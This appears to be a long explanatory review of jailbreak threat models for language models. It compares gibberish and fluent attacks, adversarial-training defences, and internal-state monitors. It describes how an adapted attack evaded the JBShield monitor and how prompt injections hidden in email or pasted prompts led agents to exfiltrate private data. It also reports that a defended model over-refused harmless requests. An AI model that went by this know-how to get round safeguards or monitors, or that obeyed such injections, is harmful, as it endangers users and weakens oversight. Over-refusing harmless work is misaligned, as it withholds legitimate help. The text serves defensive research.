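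Defences have already changed the relative effort that different attacks require for some subjects. In his talk, Davies compared two models released six months apart. His team broke the earlier one in about 10 minutes with an already public attack, but needed more than seven hours to break the later one. Jailbreaking another model took about five hours for requests about biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Most people who want forbidden answers therefore have no reason to run an optimiser. UK AISI developed its random-looking prefixes for use against biological-weapons classifiers, which are among the hardest safeguards to get past.

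Gibberish suffixes are absent from public collections, although researchers have released programs that generate them and curious users could have tried them. Rewording a role-play prompt was evidently easier. This absence is reasonable evidence about amateurs attacking the chatbots of 2023, but poor evidence about well-funded attackers facing the classifiers of 2026. Davies expects these attackers to use increasingly complex attacks as defences improve.

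## Whether resistance to one kind of attack predicts resistance to the other

A developer who has tested a model only with fluent attacks would like to know whether it also resists gibberish. Those tests could help answer this if models that resist one kind of attack tend to resist the other. Models can show this pattern even if training them against one kind doesn't make them harder to break with the other. For example, a company that takes safety seriously may train its models against both kinds, and they will then resist both.

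### Comparing success rates across models

As a small example, the table gives attack success rates, without the perplexity filter, for the ten open models that Boreiko and colleagues tested. GCG is a gibberish attack, PAIR is a fluent one, and PRS puts a gibberish suffix inside a readable template.

| Model | GCG | PAIR | PRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 36% | 4% | 82% |
| Llama 2 13B | 28% | 2% | 96% |
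| Llama 3 8B | 9% | 2% | 95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 10% | 4% | 97% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1% | 2% | 95% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24% | 15% | 94% |
| Gemma 7B | 14% | 9% | 46% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 32% | 27% | 94% |
| Starling 7B | 61% | 51% | 96% |
| Vicuna 13B | 70% | 19% | 98% |

The correlation coefficient r measures how closely two sets of rates rise and fall together. If xᵢ and yᵢ are the two rates for model i, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages,

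r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √(Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²).

The correlation r is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. The average rate is 28.5% for GCG and 13.5% for PAIR. The numerator of r is found by multiplying each model's differences from these two averages and adding up the products. Starling is 32.5 points above the GCG average and 37.5 above the PAIR average, so it contributes 32.5 × 37.5, or about 1,219, to the ten-model total of 2,203.5. The squared differences add up to 4,556.5 for GCG and 2,218.5 for PAIR, so r = 2,203.5 / √(4,556.5 × 2,218.5), or about 0.69.

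That relationship looks fairly strong, but more than half of it comes from Starling. Without Starling and Vicuna, the two models most vulnerable to GCG, r falls to 0.46. Ten models is also a very small sample, and even if it were random, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation across all ten would run from about 0.11 to 0.92. It isn't random, since six of the models are Llama models and all ten are small and old.

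GCG's success rate predicts PRS's much less well than it predicts PAIR's, although GCG and PRS both search for unreadable suffixes. The correlation between GCG and PRS is only 0.23, and it falls to 0.04 without Gemma 7B. One reason is that PRS succeeded on 82–98% of requests to nine of the ten models, which leaves little variation to predict. PRS also uses a template that helps it succeed. But a developer who took a low GCG score as evidence of resistance to gibberish would still have been badly wrong. For example, GCG broke Llama 3.2 1B on 1% of requests, and PRS broke it on 95%. Across the ten models, GCG's success rate differs from PAIR's by 15 percentage points on average and from PRS's by 61.

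*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger set of models, running 18 attacks on 33 of them. It reports success rates for both GCG and PAIR on 18 open models with ordinary training, and the correlation between the two rates is 0.80. That correlation depends on three versions of Llama 2, which resisted both attacks far better than the rest. Without them, it is −0.14. Llama 2 was therefore hard to break with either attack, but the GCG rates barely help predict which of the other 15 models would resist PAIR.

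Results from attacks that people wrote by hand can be even more misleading. *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 attacks on nine models with 160 forbidden questions. Llama 3 8B answered 39% of the questions when they were asked plainly. It answered none when they were wrapped in the AIM role-play prompt, probably because it had learned to refuse anything that looked like that prompt. GCG succeeded on 51% and PRS on 88%. A tester who tried only AIM would have overestimated the model's safety even against plain questions.

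For encoded requests, the usual ranking of models can reverse. GCG succeeded against Vicuna 7B 87% of the time, but requests in Base64 succeeded only 15% of the time. The same encoding succeeded on 49% of questions to GPT-4. A small model may fail to decode the text, in which case its apparent resistance would disappear as it became more capable.

### Training against GCG

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during training and teach it to refuse. This tests the second meaning of "predicts" more directly, because the researcher chooses which attack to train on and then tries others.

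Mazeika and colleagues did this with GCG in a method called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). One GCG attack on a model of seven billion parameters took about 20 minutes, so they kept a pool of 180 prompts instead of starting each attack afresh. At each training step, they picked eight prompts, improved them with five steps of GCG against the current model, and then updated the model. They replaced a fifth of the pool every 50 steps to keep it varied.

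Let t be the agreeable opening that GCG tries to produce and r a refusal. For each attack prompt x, the training reduces the sum of two losses:

−log(1 − p(t | x)) − log p(r | x).

The first term penalizes the model for assigning probability to the harmful opening. The penalty is 2.3 when that probability is 90% and about 0.1 when it is 10%. The second term trains the model to refuse. A third loss, on ordinary conversations, keeps the model useful.

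Zephyr 7B is the obvious comparison because it has the same base model and similar training but no R2D2. These are attack success rates over all of HarmBench's text requests.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | With R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5% | 5.5% |
| Handwritten jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
| PAP | 32.9% | 24.3% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

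A quarter of the requests are for copyrighted text, which small models can rarely reproduce, so these averages understate the contrast. On the 200 standard requests, GCG's success rate fell from 90.5% to zero, while TAP's fell only from 83.0% to 76.5%.

Training on gibberish protected the model against some fluent attacks. Handwritten prompts and AutoDAN's role-plays both lost most of their effect. One possible reason is that these attacks, like GCG, usually leave the harmful request word for word in the prompt, and R2D2 trains the model to refuse that request whatever surrounds it. PAIR, TAP and PAP reword the request, so the model has to recognise it in a form that wasn't in its training. This can't be the whole explanation, because the success rate of HarmBench's zero-shot attack, in which a language model writes prompts without feedback from the target, fell from 60.0% to 7.2%.

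Some of the protection may have come from refusing too much. *MixAT* (2025), a paper on adversarial training, reports that R2D2 answered only 33.6% of a set of harmless requests written to sound alarming, such as questions about killing a computer process. Zephyr answered 98.8% of them. A model that refuses nearly everything resists every kind of attack, so its resistance to one kind would appear to carry over to the other even if the two worked in unrelated ways.

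R2D2 was trained against optimised gibberish suffixes, but its resistance to them didn't last long either. A few months later, Andriushchenko and colleagues broke it on all 50 of their requests by combining random search with a new template, which contained an example of a harmful question and answer for the model to imitate. This readable template succeeded on 90% of requests without any suffix, so the optimised suffixes added only the last five successes.

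### Training on changes that no text can produce

Running GCG during training takes a lot of computation. R2D2 took 16 hours on eight data-centre graphics cards to train one small model. Newer methods attack embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model turns tokens into before processing them, instead of the text. An attacker with the weights can adjust those numbers smoothly, which avoids the slow search over tokens.

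Xhonneux (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, used this idea for a method known as CAT, short for continuous adversarial training. In simplified form, it looks for model weights θ that solve

min over θ of the average, over prompts x, of [ max over δ of loss(x + δ; θ) ],

where δ is a change to the embeddings of prompt x. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step trains the model to withstand it. Most of the altered embeddings correspond to no token at all, so the training attacks are neither fluent nor gibberish. Xhonneux reported that CAT nevertheless made five small models much more resistant to GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, at a fraction of the usual computing cost.

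Latent adversarial training (LAT) makes similar changes deeper in the network, to the internal states between layers. Circuit breakers instead train the model to divert internal states that lead towards harmful output, which stops the answer from developing. In principle, this defence shouldn't depend on whether the prompt was readable, because it acts on what the model is about to write.

The researchers who wrote *MixAT* suspected that continuous attacks cover too little of what fluent prompts do. Their method takes a harmful request, has a language model rewrite it with one of PAP's 40 persuasion techniques, and then adds an embedding change to the rewritten version. If R(x) is the set of rewrites of request x, training attacks have the form

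x′ + δ, with x′ in R(x) and δ no larger than ε.

Half of the training batches use rewritten requests and half use plain ones. For comparison, the team also trained one model on the rewrites alone. They tested each version of Zephyr on 40 requests, trying each request plainly and with six attacks, and counted how many got through in at least one of those seven ways. The last column gives the share of harmless requests that sound alarming that the model answered.

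| Training | PAP | PAIR | GCG | Any of the seven | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.5% | 97.5% | 85.0% | 100% | 98.8% |
| GCG (R2D2) | 65.0% | 7.5% | 0% | 77.5% | 33.6% |
| Persuasive rewrites | 2.5% | 15.0% | 55.0% | 77.5% | 94.0% |
| Embedding changes (CAT) | 25.0% | 55.0% | 12.5% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| MixAT | 0% | 0% | 12.5% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 0% | 5.0% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 56.4% |

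Models trained on either gibberish or persuasion remained open to the other, and each still failed on 77.5% of requests when the attacker could choose the method. Training on rewrites reduced GCG's success on Zephyr from 85% to 55%, but this benefit didn't appear on other models. On Llama 3 8B, GCG succeeded 47.5% of the time before training on rewrites and 52.5% after. On two larger Qwen models, the rate went from 70% to 67.5% on one and from 70% to 80% on the other. With only 40 requests, differences of this size could be chance, but there is no sign of protection.

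Training on rewrites helped against other fluent attacks. On Zephyr, it cut PAIR's success rate from 97.5% to 15% and TAP's from 85% to 5%, although its training included neither attack. The fluent attacks therefore shared some feature that training could target, at least on that model. On Qwen2.5 32B, however, PAIR still succeeded 92.5% of the time.

The two papers report different results on which fluent attacks defeat R2D2. HarmBench reports that PAIR succeeds on about half of all requests, whereas *MixAT* reports 7.5%. PAP succeeds on 24.3% in HarmBench and 65% in *MixAT*. HarmBench averages over several prompts per request, and *MixAT* may have counted a success if any of them worked. That would explain why its PAP rates are higher, even on undefended Zephyr, but not why its PAIR rate is lower. In both papers, R2D2 stops GCG but at least one fluent attack gets past it.

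When a tenth of the training prompts were gibberish from GCG, most of the remaining gap closed, and the any-attack rate on Zephyr fell to 7.5%. But training time on a single graphics card rose from about 2 hours to 16, and the model refused more harmless requests. Updating the attacks as the model changed also helped. When the team generated all the attacks in advance against the untrained Llama 3 8B, the any-attack rate was 52.5%, compared with 25% when they generated attacks during training.

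### A fluent attack that the training had not covered

A low any-attack rate covers only the attacks on the list. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) adds an attack that uses a diffusion language model, which fills in missing text in any order instead of writing from left to right. Given the opening of a harmful answer, the diffusion model can write prompts that could plausibly have led to it, without using gradients from the target model.

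They tested several versions of Llama 3 8B on 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N, in the third column, keeps sending randomly altered copies of each request until one works.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Diffusion-written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% |
| CAT | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% |
| LAT | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% |
| MixAT with some GCG | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% |
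| Diffusion-written prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% |
| Diffusion-written prompts and CAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% |

A defence's result against one fluent attack was a poor guide to its result against another, and the same was true of attacks that distort the text. Circuit breakers held PAIR to a 9% success rate but failed on 92% of requests when a diffusion model wrote the prompts, although both attacks use ordinary language. They stopped GCG almost completely but let through more than half of the Best-of-N attempts, which rely on random alterations. Resistance seems to carry over from one kind of attack to the other when only GCG and PAIR are compared, since every defence that lowered one's success rate also lowered the other's.

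Training on the diffusion-written prompts alone cut the success rate of GCG's gibberish prompts by about half but did very little against Best-of-N. Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with the two steps of adversarial training. The inner step searches for the worst change near a given prompt, which CAT does well. The outer step averages over a fixed collection of prompts, and if that collection leaves out a common way of asking, the model never learns to refuse it. A request put into the past tense can then succeed where a carefully optimised string fails. Their own method improves both steps by applying CAT to 1,600 prompts from the diffusion model. It had the lowest any-attack rate, 36%, compared with 77% for MixAT.

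That comparison favors the new method, because the same diffusion model generated both its training prompts and the test prompts. Prompts from another generator might expose other gaps. The prompts also vary in linguistic quality, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, so some may read awkwardly. Training also made every model refuse more harmless requests, except the one with circuit breakers, whose training included the harmless requests used in the test. The untrained model answered 66% of those requests, while the models trained with CAT and the new method each answered 46%.

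The MixAT results show how quickly a reassuring figure can become outdated. In its developers' tests on Llama 3 8B, the version with GCG failed on 15% of requests when the attacker could choose among the attacks. When another team also gave the attacker diffusion-written prompts, it failed on 77%. The two teams used different requests and judges, but PAIR and GCG still rarely succeeded in the second test, so the new attack accounts for nearly all of the rise.

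PAIR's strength also differs from paper to paper. For Llama 3 8B, Hu and colleagues found that CAT cut PAIR's success rate from 30% to 13%, while *MixAT* reports a rise from 67.5% to 70%. One explanation is that CAT stops only a weak version of the attack, since PAIR did much better on the undefended model in *MixAT*'s tests.

### Twelve defences and four families of attack

*The Attacker Moves Second* tested each of 12 defences against whichever one or two of four attack families seemed most promising. It therefore doesn't show that defences fail against every kind of attack, though it is often cited as proof of this. Only two of the defences mainly target jailbreaks, and the others deal with prompt injection.

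| Attack family | Defences attacked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradients (GCG) | RPO | 96% |
| Reinforcement learning | RPO, circuit breakers, StruQ, Data Sentinel | 98%, 100%, 100%, over 80% |
| Search guided by a language model | Eight defences for agents | 71–99% |
| People | The same eight | At least one success in every scenario |

The figure for Data Sentinel measures how accurately the model did the attacker's task instead of the user's. RPO is an optimised safety instruction that developers add to the prompt. It is the only one of the 12 defences that was tested against both GCG and a fluent attack, and both broke it. The paper has no example of a defence that stopped one kind of attack and not the other, but the researchers hardly looked for one. They mostly avoided gradient attacks because they consider them unreliable on text.

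In the reinforcement-learning attack, a language model without safety training wrote a prompt, received the defended system's answer and a score, and tried again for up to five rounds. It ran 32 of these sessions for each request, and the training rewarded prompts that scored well. The model also received the section of the defence's paper that explains the method. One prompt that succeeded against RPO asked for material for a spy thriller. It resembled handwritten jailbreaks and needed no odd characters.

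This attack broke circuit breakers on every request. Together with the 92% for diffusion-written prompts, that is good evidence that their low GCG rate did little to predict their resistance to fluent attacks. They are also vulnerable to some optimised attacks. Derya and Sunar (2026), in *Revisiting JBShield*, cite an attack on the embeddings that broke both released models every time. It made three changes to the attack used in the original evaluation. It requires control of the model's internals, so its success doesn't show that a typed suffix would work.

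The agent tests compare fixed and adaptive attacks, both written in readable text. The fixed attack was a standard paragraph of instructions hidden in the agent's data. The adaptive attack used Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve earlier attempts, with up to 800 queries per scenario. The models in this comparison had no additional defence.

| Model | Fixed injection | Adaptive search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% |
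| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% |

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against injections. That training cut the fixed attack's success rate from 35% to 5%, but the adaptive attack's only from 100% to 96%. Both attacks use the same kind of English, so whether an attacker can adapt mattered far more here than whether the text was natural. GPT-5 Mini resisted both attacks better than the other models, which is weak evidence that resistance carries over between attacks of this kind.

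The same problem affects filters. Chu and colleagues found that PromptGuard, a small classifier that looks for jailbreaks and injections, reduced PRS's success rate to zero, while PAIR and TAP stayed above 15% with all eight defences they tried. They concluded that attacks built on a fixed template are easy to stop and of low practical importance. But they did not adapt PRS's template to PromptGuard. In the agent tests, an adaptive search got past PromptGuard in 94% of scenarios when it was protecting Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those attacks were injections, not direct jailbreaks, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the 0% probably reflects a familiar template more than a general weakness of optimised attacks.

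As a group, people did better than the automated search. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69%. This compares a crowd with a single run of a program. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios; the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored below the search. Resistance to the program therefore did not guarantee resistance to a determined group, although both wrote ordinary text.

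The researchers liken training on a fixed set of attacks to early defences for image classifiers, which new attacks soon broke. They write that image classifiers gained real protection only from training that searched for attacks as the model changed, and only against the type of attack searched for. R2D2 fits this description closely, since it searched for attacks during training and its protection was strongest against the type it searched for.

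### Whether jailbreaks share an internal mechanism

If all successful jailbreaks changed a model's internal state in the same way, a defence that blocked the change would stop both gibberish and fluent attacks. Research on refusal gives some reason to hope that they do. Derya and Sunar report that Arditi and colleagues found that refusal in 13 chat models depends on a single direction in the internal state. One can find such a direction by subtracting the model's average state on harmless requests from its average state on harmful ones. The more a prompt's state points that way, the more likely the model is to refuse, and GCG suffixes work by suppressing this signal.

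Two attacks can have the same final effect through different mechanisms. A suffix might suppress the refusal signal by drawing attention away from the request, as Ben-Tov and colleagues' experiments suggest, while a persuasive rewrite might never trigger the signal because the request seems innocent. Training that keeps the model's attention on the request would then not protect against the rewrite.

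JBShield, a defence that monitors a model's internal states, treats the jailbreak mechanism as partly shared across attack families. It looks for a "toxic" direction common to all harmful requests and a "jailbreak" direction calculated separately for each family, which may come from a different layer for each. It raises an alarm only if both signals are strong. Derya and Sunar point out that this design implicitly assumes the defender knows which family an incoming attack belongs to. The design reflects its developers' view that attack families differ inside the model, but doesn't test it.

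Derya and Sunar then showed that even attacks from one family can reach the same result through different internal routes. JBShield had reported a 0% success rate for GCG attacks on Llama 3 8B. Derya and Sunar changed GCG's loss so that the search suppressed the refusal direction and kept the toxic signal below the alarm threshold. The new suffixes succeeded 46.2% of the time on average. The jailbreak signal stayed strong, but the alarm needed both signals.

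Their replacement defence takes 15 measurements of how closely a prompt's state matches the refusal direction, across several layers and several positions in the text. It flags combinations that neither harmless nor plainly harmful prompts produce. It needs no examples of jailbreaks, so in principle it could catch a kind that nobody has seen. It would rate one of the new suffix attacks as more suspicious than an ordinary prompt 99% of the time. When Derya and Sunar redesigned the attack with full knowledge of this defence, the best version succeeded 7% of the time and used 13 times as much computing power. But all of these attacks were built on GCG, so the results don't show whether a fluent jailbreak would leave the same unusual pattern.

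Defences that change the model's internals provide a more direct test, and the results so far count against a single shared mechanism. The add-ons that Wertheizer and colleagues trained stopped nearly all transferred GCG attacks but had little effect on TAP. Circuit breakers, which are meant to catch harmful content as it forms whatever the prompt, stopped GCG but failed against diffusion-written prompts. It is still possible that these prompts lead to the same internal state and that the training covered too few examples of it. If so, training on more varied prompts would fix the problem, and Hu and colleagues did find that training on 16 diffusion-written prompts per request instead of one reduced that attack's success from 54% to 22%.

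## Whether a threat model should constrain naturalness

A developer who tests a model only with fluent prompts can't assume that it also resists gibberish. Researchers may still have good reasons to limit which attacks they count, but they disagree about whether those limits should depend on how natural a prompt sounds. The answer depends partly on who writes the prompt and who sees it before the model acts on it.

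### A shared limit on fluency

Boreiko and colleagues give two reasons for making fluency a condition of success. First, attacks are otherwise hard to compare. Papers on jailbreaks report different mixtures of success rate, readability, queries, running time and prompt length, so a method that succeeds more often may be better or may just have been less constrained. Boreiko and colleagues credit much of the later progress on defences in image recognition to an early agreement among researchers on how much an attacker could change a picture. Second, perplexity filters are an established defence, so in practice attacks already have to get past them.

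The same aims explain why the filter uses counts of token pairs. A developer could score each prompt with the chat model itself, but an attacker would then have to run that model on every candidate prompt. The defence might look strong only because attacking it took so much computing power. Looking up pairs in a table takes very little computation, so other researchers can attack the filter thoroughly.

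In their own results, the limit did not change the ranking of the attacks once the team had adapted each one to it. Averaged over ten models, PRS had the highest success rate both with and without the limit, followed by GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST. Applying the limit to the original attacks would have moved PRS and GCG from the top of the list to the bottom, so the ranking depended much more on whether the attacks were adapted than on whether there was a limit.

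The argument from existing filters is weaker. As evidence that such filters are established, Boreiko and colleagues cite two research papers that tested them, and no commercial service. If a service does run a filter, a threat model can list it among the defences. Let J(x) be 1 if prompt x would get a harmful answer from the model, and F(x) be 1 if x passes the service's filter. An attack on the service succeeds when

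F(x) × J(x) = 1.

A tester who attacks the whole service gets the right F automatically, whatever filter the company is running. A tester who instead imposes a fluency rule on attackers has to choose an F from the literature. If the company's filter is looser than this F or doesn't exist, the tester discards attacks that would have worked. If the filter is stricter, the tester counts attacks the company would have blocked.

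Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that, in image recognition, agreement on one limit held back work on threat models that constrain other properties of the input. Researchers who agreed on a table of token pairs might likewise become very good at handling strings that satisfy it.

### Allowing any string

Carlini and colleagues argued in 2023 that a malicious user has no reason to be stealthy, so a test of the worst case should allow any input. The logic is simple. If A is the set of all prompts and N the set of natural ones, every member of N is also in A, so

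max J(x) over N ≤ max J(x) over A.

A model that withstands every natural string may still fail on an unnatural one. Restricting the test to natural strings can therefore make the model look safer than it is, and it can never reveal a failure that a test of all strings would miss. Boreiko and colleagues concede part of this when they write that human testers have missed many unnatural but very successful automated attacks.

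However, when a threat model allows any string, there are far too many for testers to try them all. They can only run searches, and a search may fail because the optimiser is weak. In 2023, GCG could not get past a perplexity filter, and the filter looked sufficient until better-adapted searches succeeded. Testers who try only one old method can therefore be falsely reassured even under a threat model that permits gibberish.

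Worst-case results may also be useless for comparing models. Davies reported in December 2025 that every leading model his team tested could still be broken. If every model fails, the result can't show whether a developer's safeguards have improved or which model most needs a government's attention. But the effort required ranged from minutes to hours. Scores on capability tests accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so more capable models were not reliably harder to break. Davies attributes gains in resistance to investment in safeguards. A test that records only whether somebody eventually found a jailbreak would miss them.

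### Starting from real attackers

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start with the attacker's goal and then work out which inputs that attacker could use. Apruzzese and colleagues made a related complaint in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022). They argue that attackers of machine-learning systems mostly use simple tactics, so security staff have given little priority to the elaborate attacks in research papers. They also call for threat models that include the attacker's costs.

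Ordinary users mostly write readable jailbreaks. Restricting a threat model to natural prompts for this reason assumes that attackers will keep writing readable jailbreaks even after those stop working.

Real attackers also don't need to compute gradients if a skilled team has already published a string that anyone can paste. Anthropic's draft severity scale accounts for this. A gibberish prefix that scores zero for discoverability while specialists keep it secret would get the maximum score once it was public, even though the text would be just as unnatural.

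Evidence about real attackers is more useful for deciding what to fix first than for deciding what a threat model should cover. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, expect prompts copied word for word from the internet to work less well than fresh variations, because companies patch exact attacks that circulate widely. Yet two months earlier, Struppek and colleagues had found that one such prompt, written for the previous DeepSeek model, still worked unchanged on its successor. A developer in that position should deal with the public prompt before optimised prefixes. That is a reason to give gibberish a lower priority, but not to leave it out of the threat model.

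### Measuring what a jailbreak costs

A threat model can leave the wording of prompts unconstrained and instead specify the attacker's access, the feedback from each attempt, the cost and the possible harm. The leaderboard that the research non-profit FAR.AI published in July 2026 mostly takes this approach. In its technical report, Timm and colleagues estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading hosted models.

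The team collected 67 techniques, mostly adapted from papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request on their own, as role-play and documents for the model to complete do. Another 21 strengthen an attack, for example by claiming authority. A further 17 change the form of the text, and the remaining six are follow-up messages. An attacker could combine these techniques in more than 100 million ways. The team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced tester had assembled.

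They first tried each combination on eight requests in each of five subjects: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. If a combination worked on at least half of a subject's requests, they tried it on 24 new ones, and if it worked on half of those, on the full set of 72. They counted it as universal for that subject if it worked on at least 75% of the full set.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
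|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

For the two models with no successes, we can only estimate a statistical lower bound on the number of combinations an attacker would have to test. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true share that would work is probably below about 0.3%, so an attacker would have to test more than 300 on average. There may also be no working combination among the 100 million.

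A skilled attacker does much better than random search. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's combinations were universal, compared with 6% of the random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were 46% and 2%. An experienced attacker should therefore pay much less than the table suggests. However, both approaches tended to succeed more often on the same pairings of model and subject. Across the ten pairings of these two models with the five subjects, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93.

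The leaderboard does not require prompts to look natural. The 17 changes of form include Base64, letter substitution and turning text into pictures, so some prompts are unreadable without decoding. Timm and colleagues left out GCG and UK AISI's search for random-looking prefixes because of the resources required, not because the prompts look unnatural. Both methods search against a model repeatedly, which was impractical for so many prompts and requests.

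That omission matters most for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Timm and colleagues say that prepared prompts tend to stop making progress against the most robust models, where a search can do better. UK AISI's queries against the classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5 cost $330. The comparison is partly unfair, because Sonnet 4.5 is an older model and the method took months to develop, but an attacker who already had a working search program might spend well under $14,000. Boreiko and colleagues' worry about expensive filters applies here too, because a model can look secure when the attacks that would break it cost too much to test.

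Errors by the automatic judge add further uncertainty. On 600 answers labelled by people, it missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly passed 2.3% of the failures. Suppose those error rates applied equally to every attack. A jailbreak that worked on 98% of requests would then have a measured rate of

0.764 × 0.98 + 0.023 × 0.02 ≈ 75%,

which barely reaches the threshold, and one that worked on 80% would measure about 62% and not count as universal. It would be surprising if 385 of the attacks on Grok 4.5 were all that reliable, so the judge probably missed fewer successes among the strongest attacks. Even so, the counts are more likely to be too low than too high.

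An attacker who only needs one of the four models to comply can choose the cheapest, so the cost is

min(c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄) = $58,

where each c is the cost of breaking one model. Raising the cost for Fable 5 to a million dollars wouldn't affect that attacker. It would affect someone who needs an ability that only Fable 5 has. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* puts the lowest cost in a single subject at $24, for cyberattacks with Grok 4.5.

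The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company Gray Swan's public record of its safety tests, uses a simpler measure of effort, the estimated chance that one attempt breaks a model's safeguards. For chemical weapons, the estimate was 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need an average of about 71 attempts (1/0.014) against Astra and about 18 against Neon. Real attempts aren't independent, since an attacker who knows what failed will try something different.

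These numbers go out of date quickly. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the number of expert combinations that were universal for biology fell from ten to zero, while the numbers for the other four subjects stayed about the same or rose. The dollar figures also assume that the attacker has FAR.AI's own tools. A fixed fluency limit gives the same answer every time, which helps a researcher compare two optimisers but is less useful to a company that wants to know whether somebody can currently break its product.

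### Rating the harm

The effort needed to find a jailbreak doesn't indicate how much harm it could do. Developers and outside testers often disagree about how much harm that is. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, from experience at FAR.AI, that AI companies listen to reports but "contest severity" and set their own timetables for fixing problems.

Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks has five levels, from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers may raise the final level but not lower it. They might raise it, for instance, if the developer has no quick fix or if the jailbreak becomes worse when combined with another.

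The scale scores a jailbreak on capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery, none of which depends on what the prompt looks like. Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find the flaw before anyone else could would have been serious. The same jailbreak would now rate zero, even though the model does the same thing, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

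In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, proposed its own system for rating jailbreaks. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to CVSS, the standard scale for rating software flaws, and reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These criteria closely resemble Anthropic's and don't include naturalness.

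Readability can still affect such a score indirectly. Most people can reword a readable role-play prompt after a developer blocks it, but few can repair an optimised string, so the role-play may be easier to keep using. A reviewer can score it higher for that reason, but also scoring fluency separately would count the same advantage twice.

### Who sees the prompt before it takes effect

In a direct chat, the user doesn't need wording that would fool a person, because the user wrote or chose the prompt and company staff may see it only later, if at all. The user does have to avoid losing the account, and a long series of blocked queries can reveal a search for jailbreaks. But that risk limits behaviour over time, and it applies equally to a hundred blocked role-plays and a hundred blocked strings of symbols.

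An AI agent that reads third-party text is different, because its owner may see the hostile text and intervene. Let p be the chance that the agent obeys an injection and q the chance that the owner notices in time. If the two are independent, the attack succeeds with probability

p × (1 − q).

The better attack can depend on the owner's habits, even when the text of each injection stays the same. Suppose that a gibberish injection has p = 40% and q = 50%, while a readable one has p = 30% and q = 10%. The gibberish injection succeeds 20% of the time and the readable one 27%, so the attacker should choose the readable one. But if the agent reads and acts on the message while its owner is asleep, q is zero for both, and the attacker should choose the gibberish injection, which now succeeds 40% of the time compared with 30% for the readable one.

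Readable text can also look more suspicious than random characters. An email that openly orders an assistant to forward confidential files is fluent, but the assistant's owner would probably notice it. A line of random characters at the bottom of an email might pass for a tracking code. The attacker needs text that doesn't make the owner intervene, and fluency is only a rough proxy for that.

A threat model for open-weight models has little reason to constrain naturalness. Somebody who has downloaded the weights can leave out the filters, write the beginning of the model's reply or retrain the model to stop refusing, and so may not need a jailbreak prompt. Davies' team found open-weight models about 15 times as easy to compromise as closed ones. The constraint matters only if a company hosts the model and controls its inputs, in which case users are in the same position as those of any other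 hosted chatbot.

In another kind of attack, the victim pastes in the hostile prompt. A stranger might offer a prompt that supposedly improves a CV, and the victim copies it into a chatbot along with private details. In *Imprompter* (2024), Fu and colleagues used optimisation to make unreadable prompts that attack AI agents. One made Mistral's Le Chat pick out personal information from the conversation and send it to the attacker nearly 80% of the time.

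An attacker who needs a victim to paste a prompt into a chatbot benefits if the victim can't read it. A prompt in plain English would have to tell the chatbot to collect the victim's personal details and send them to a stranger, and a victim who read that would be unlikely to paste it. Some people will also refuse to paste gibberish, so the attacker needs a believable story about what it does. But a threat model that admits only natural prompts would exclude this attack because the prompt is unreadable, which is also what hides its purpose from the victim.

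### Two threat models side by side

The table gives invented threat models for a hosted chatbot and an email agent, without a naturalness rule.

| | Hosted chatbot | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Attacker** | The user | A stranger who knows the owner's address |
| **Goal** | Detailed answers to at least eight of ten questions about a chemical weapon | A copy of a private contract from the owner's mailbox |
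| **Knowledge** | Published descriptions of the safeguards | Which product the owner uses |
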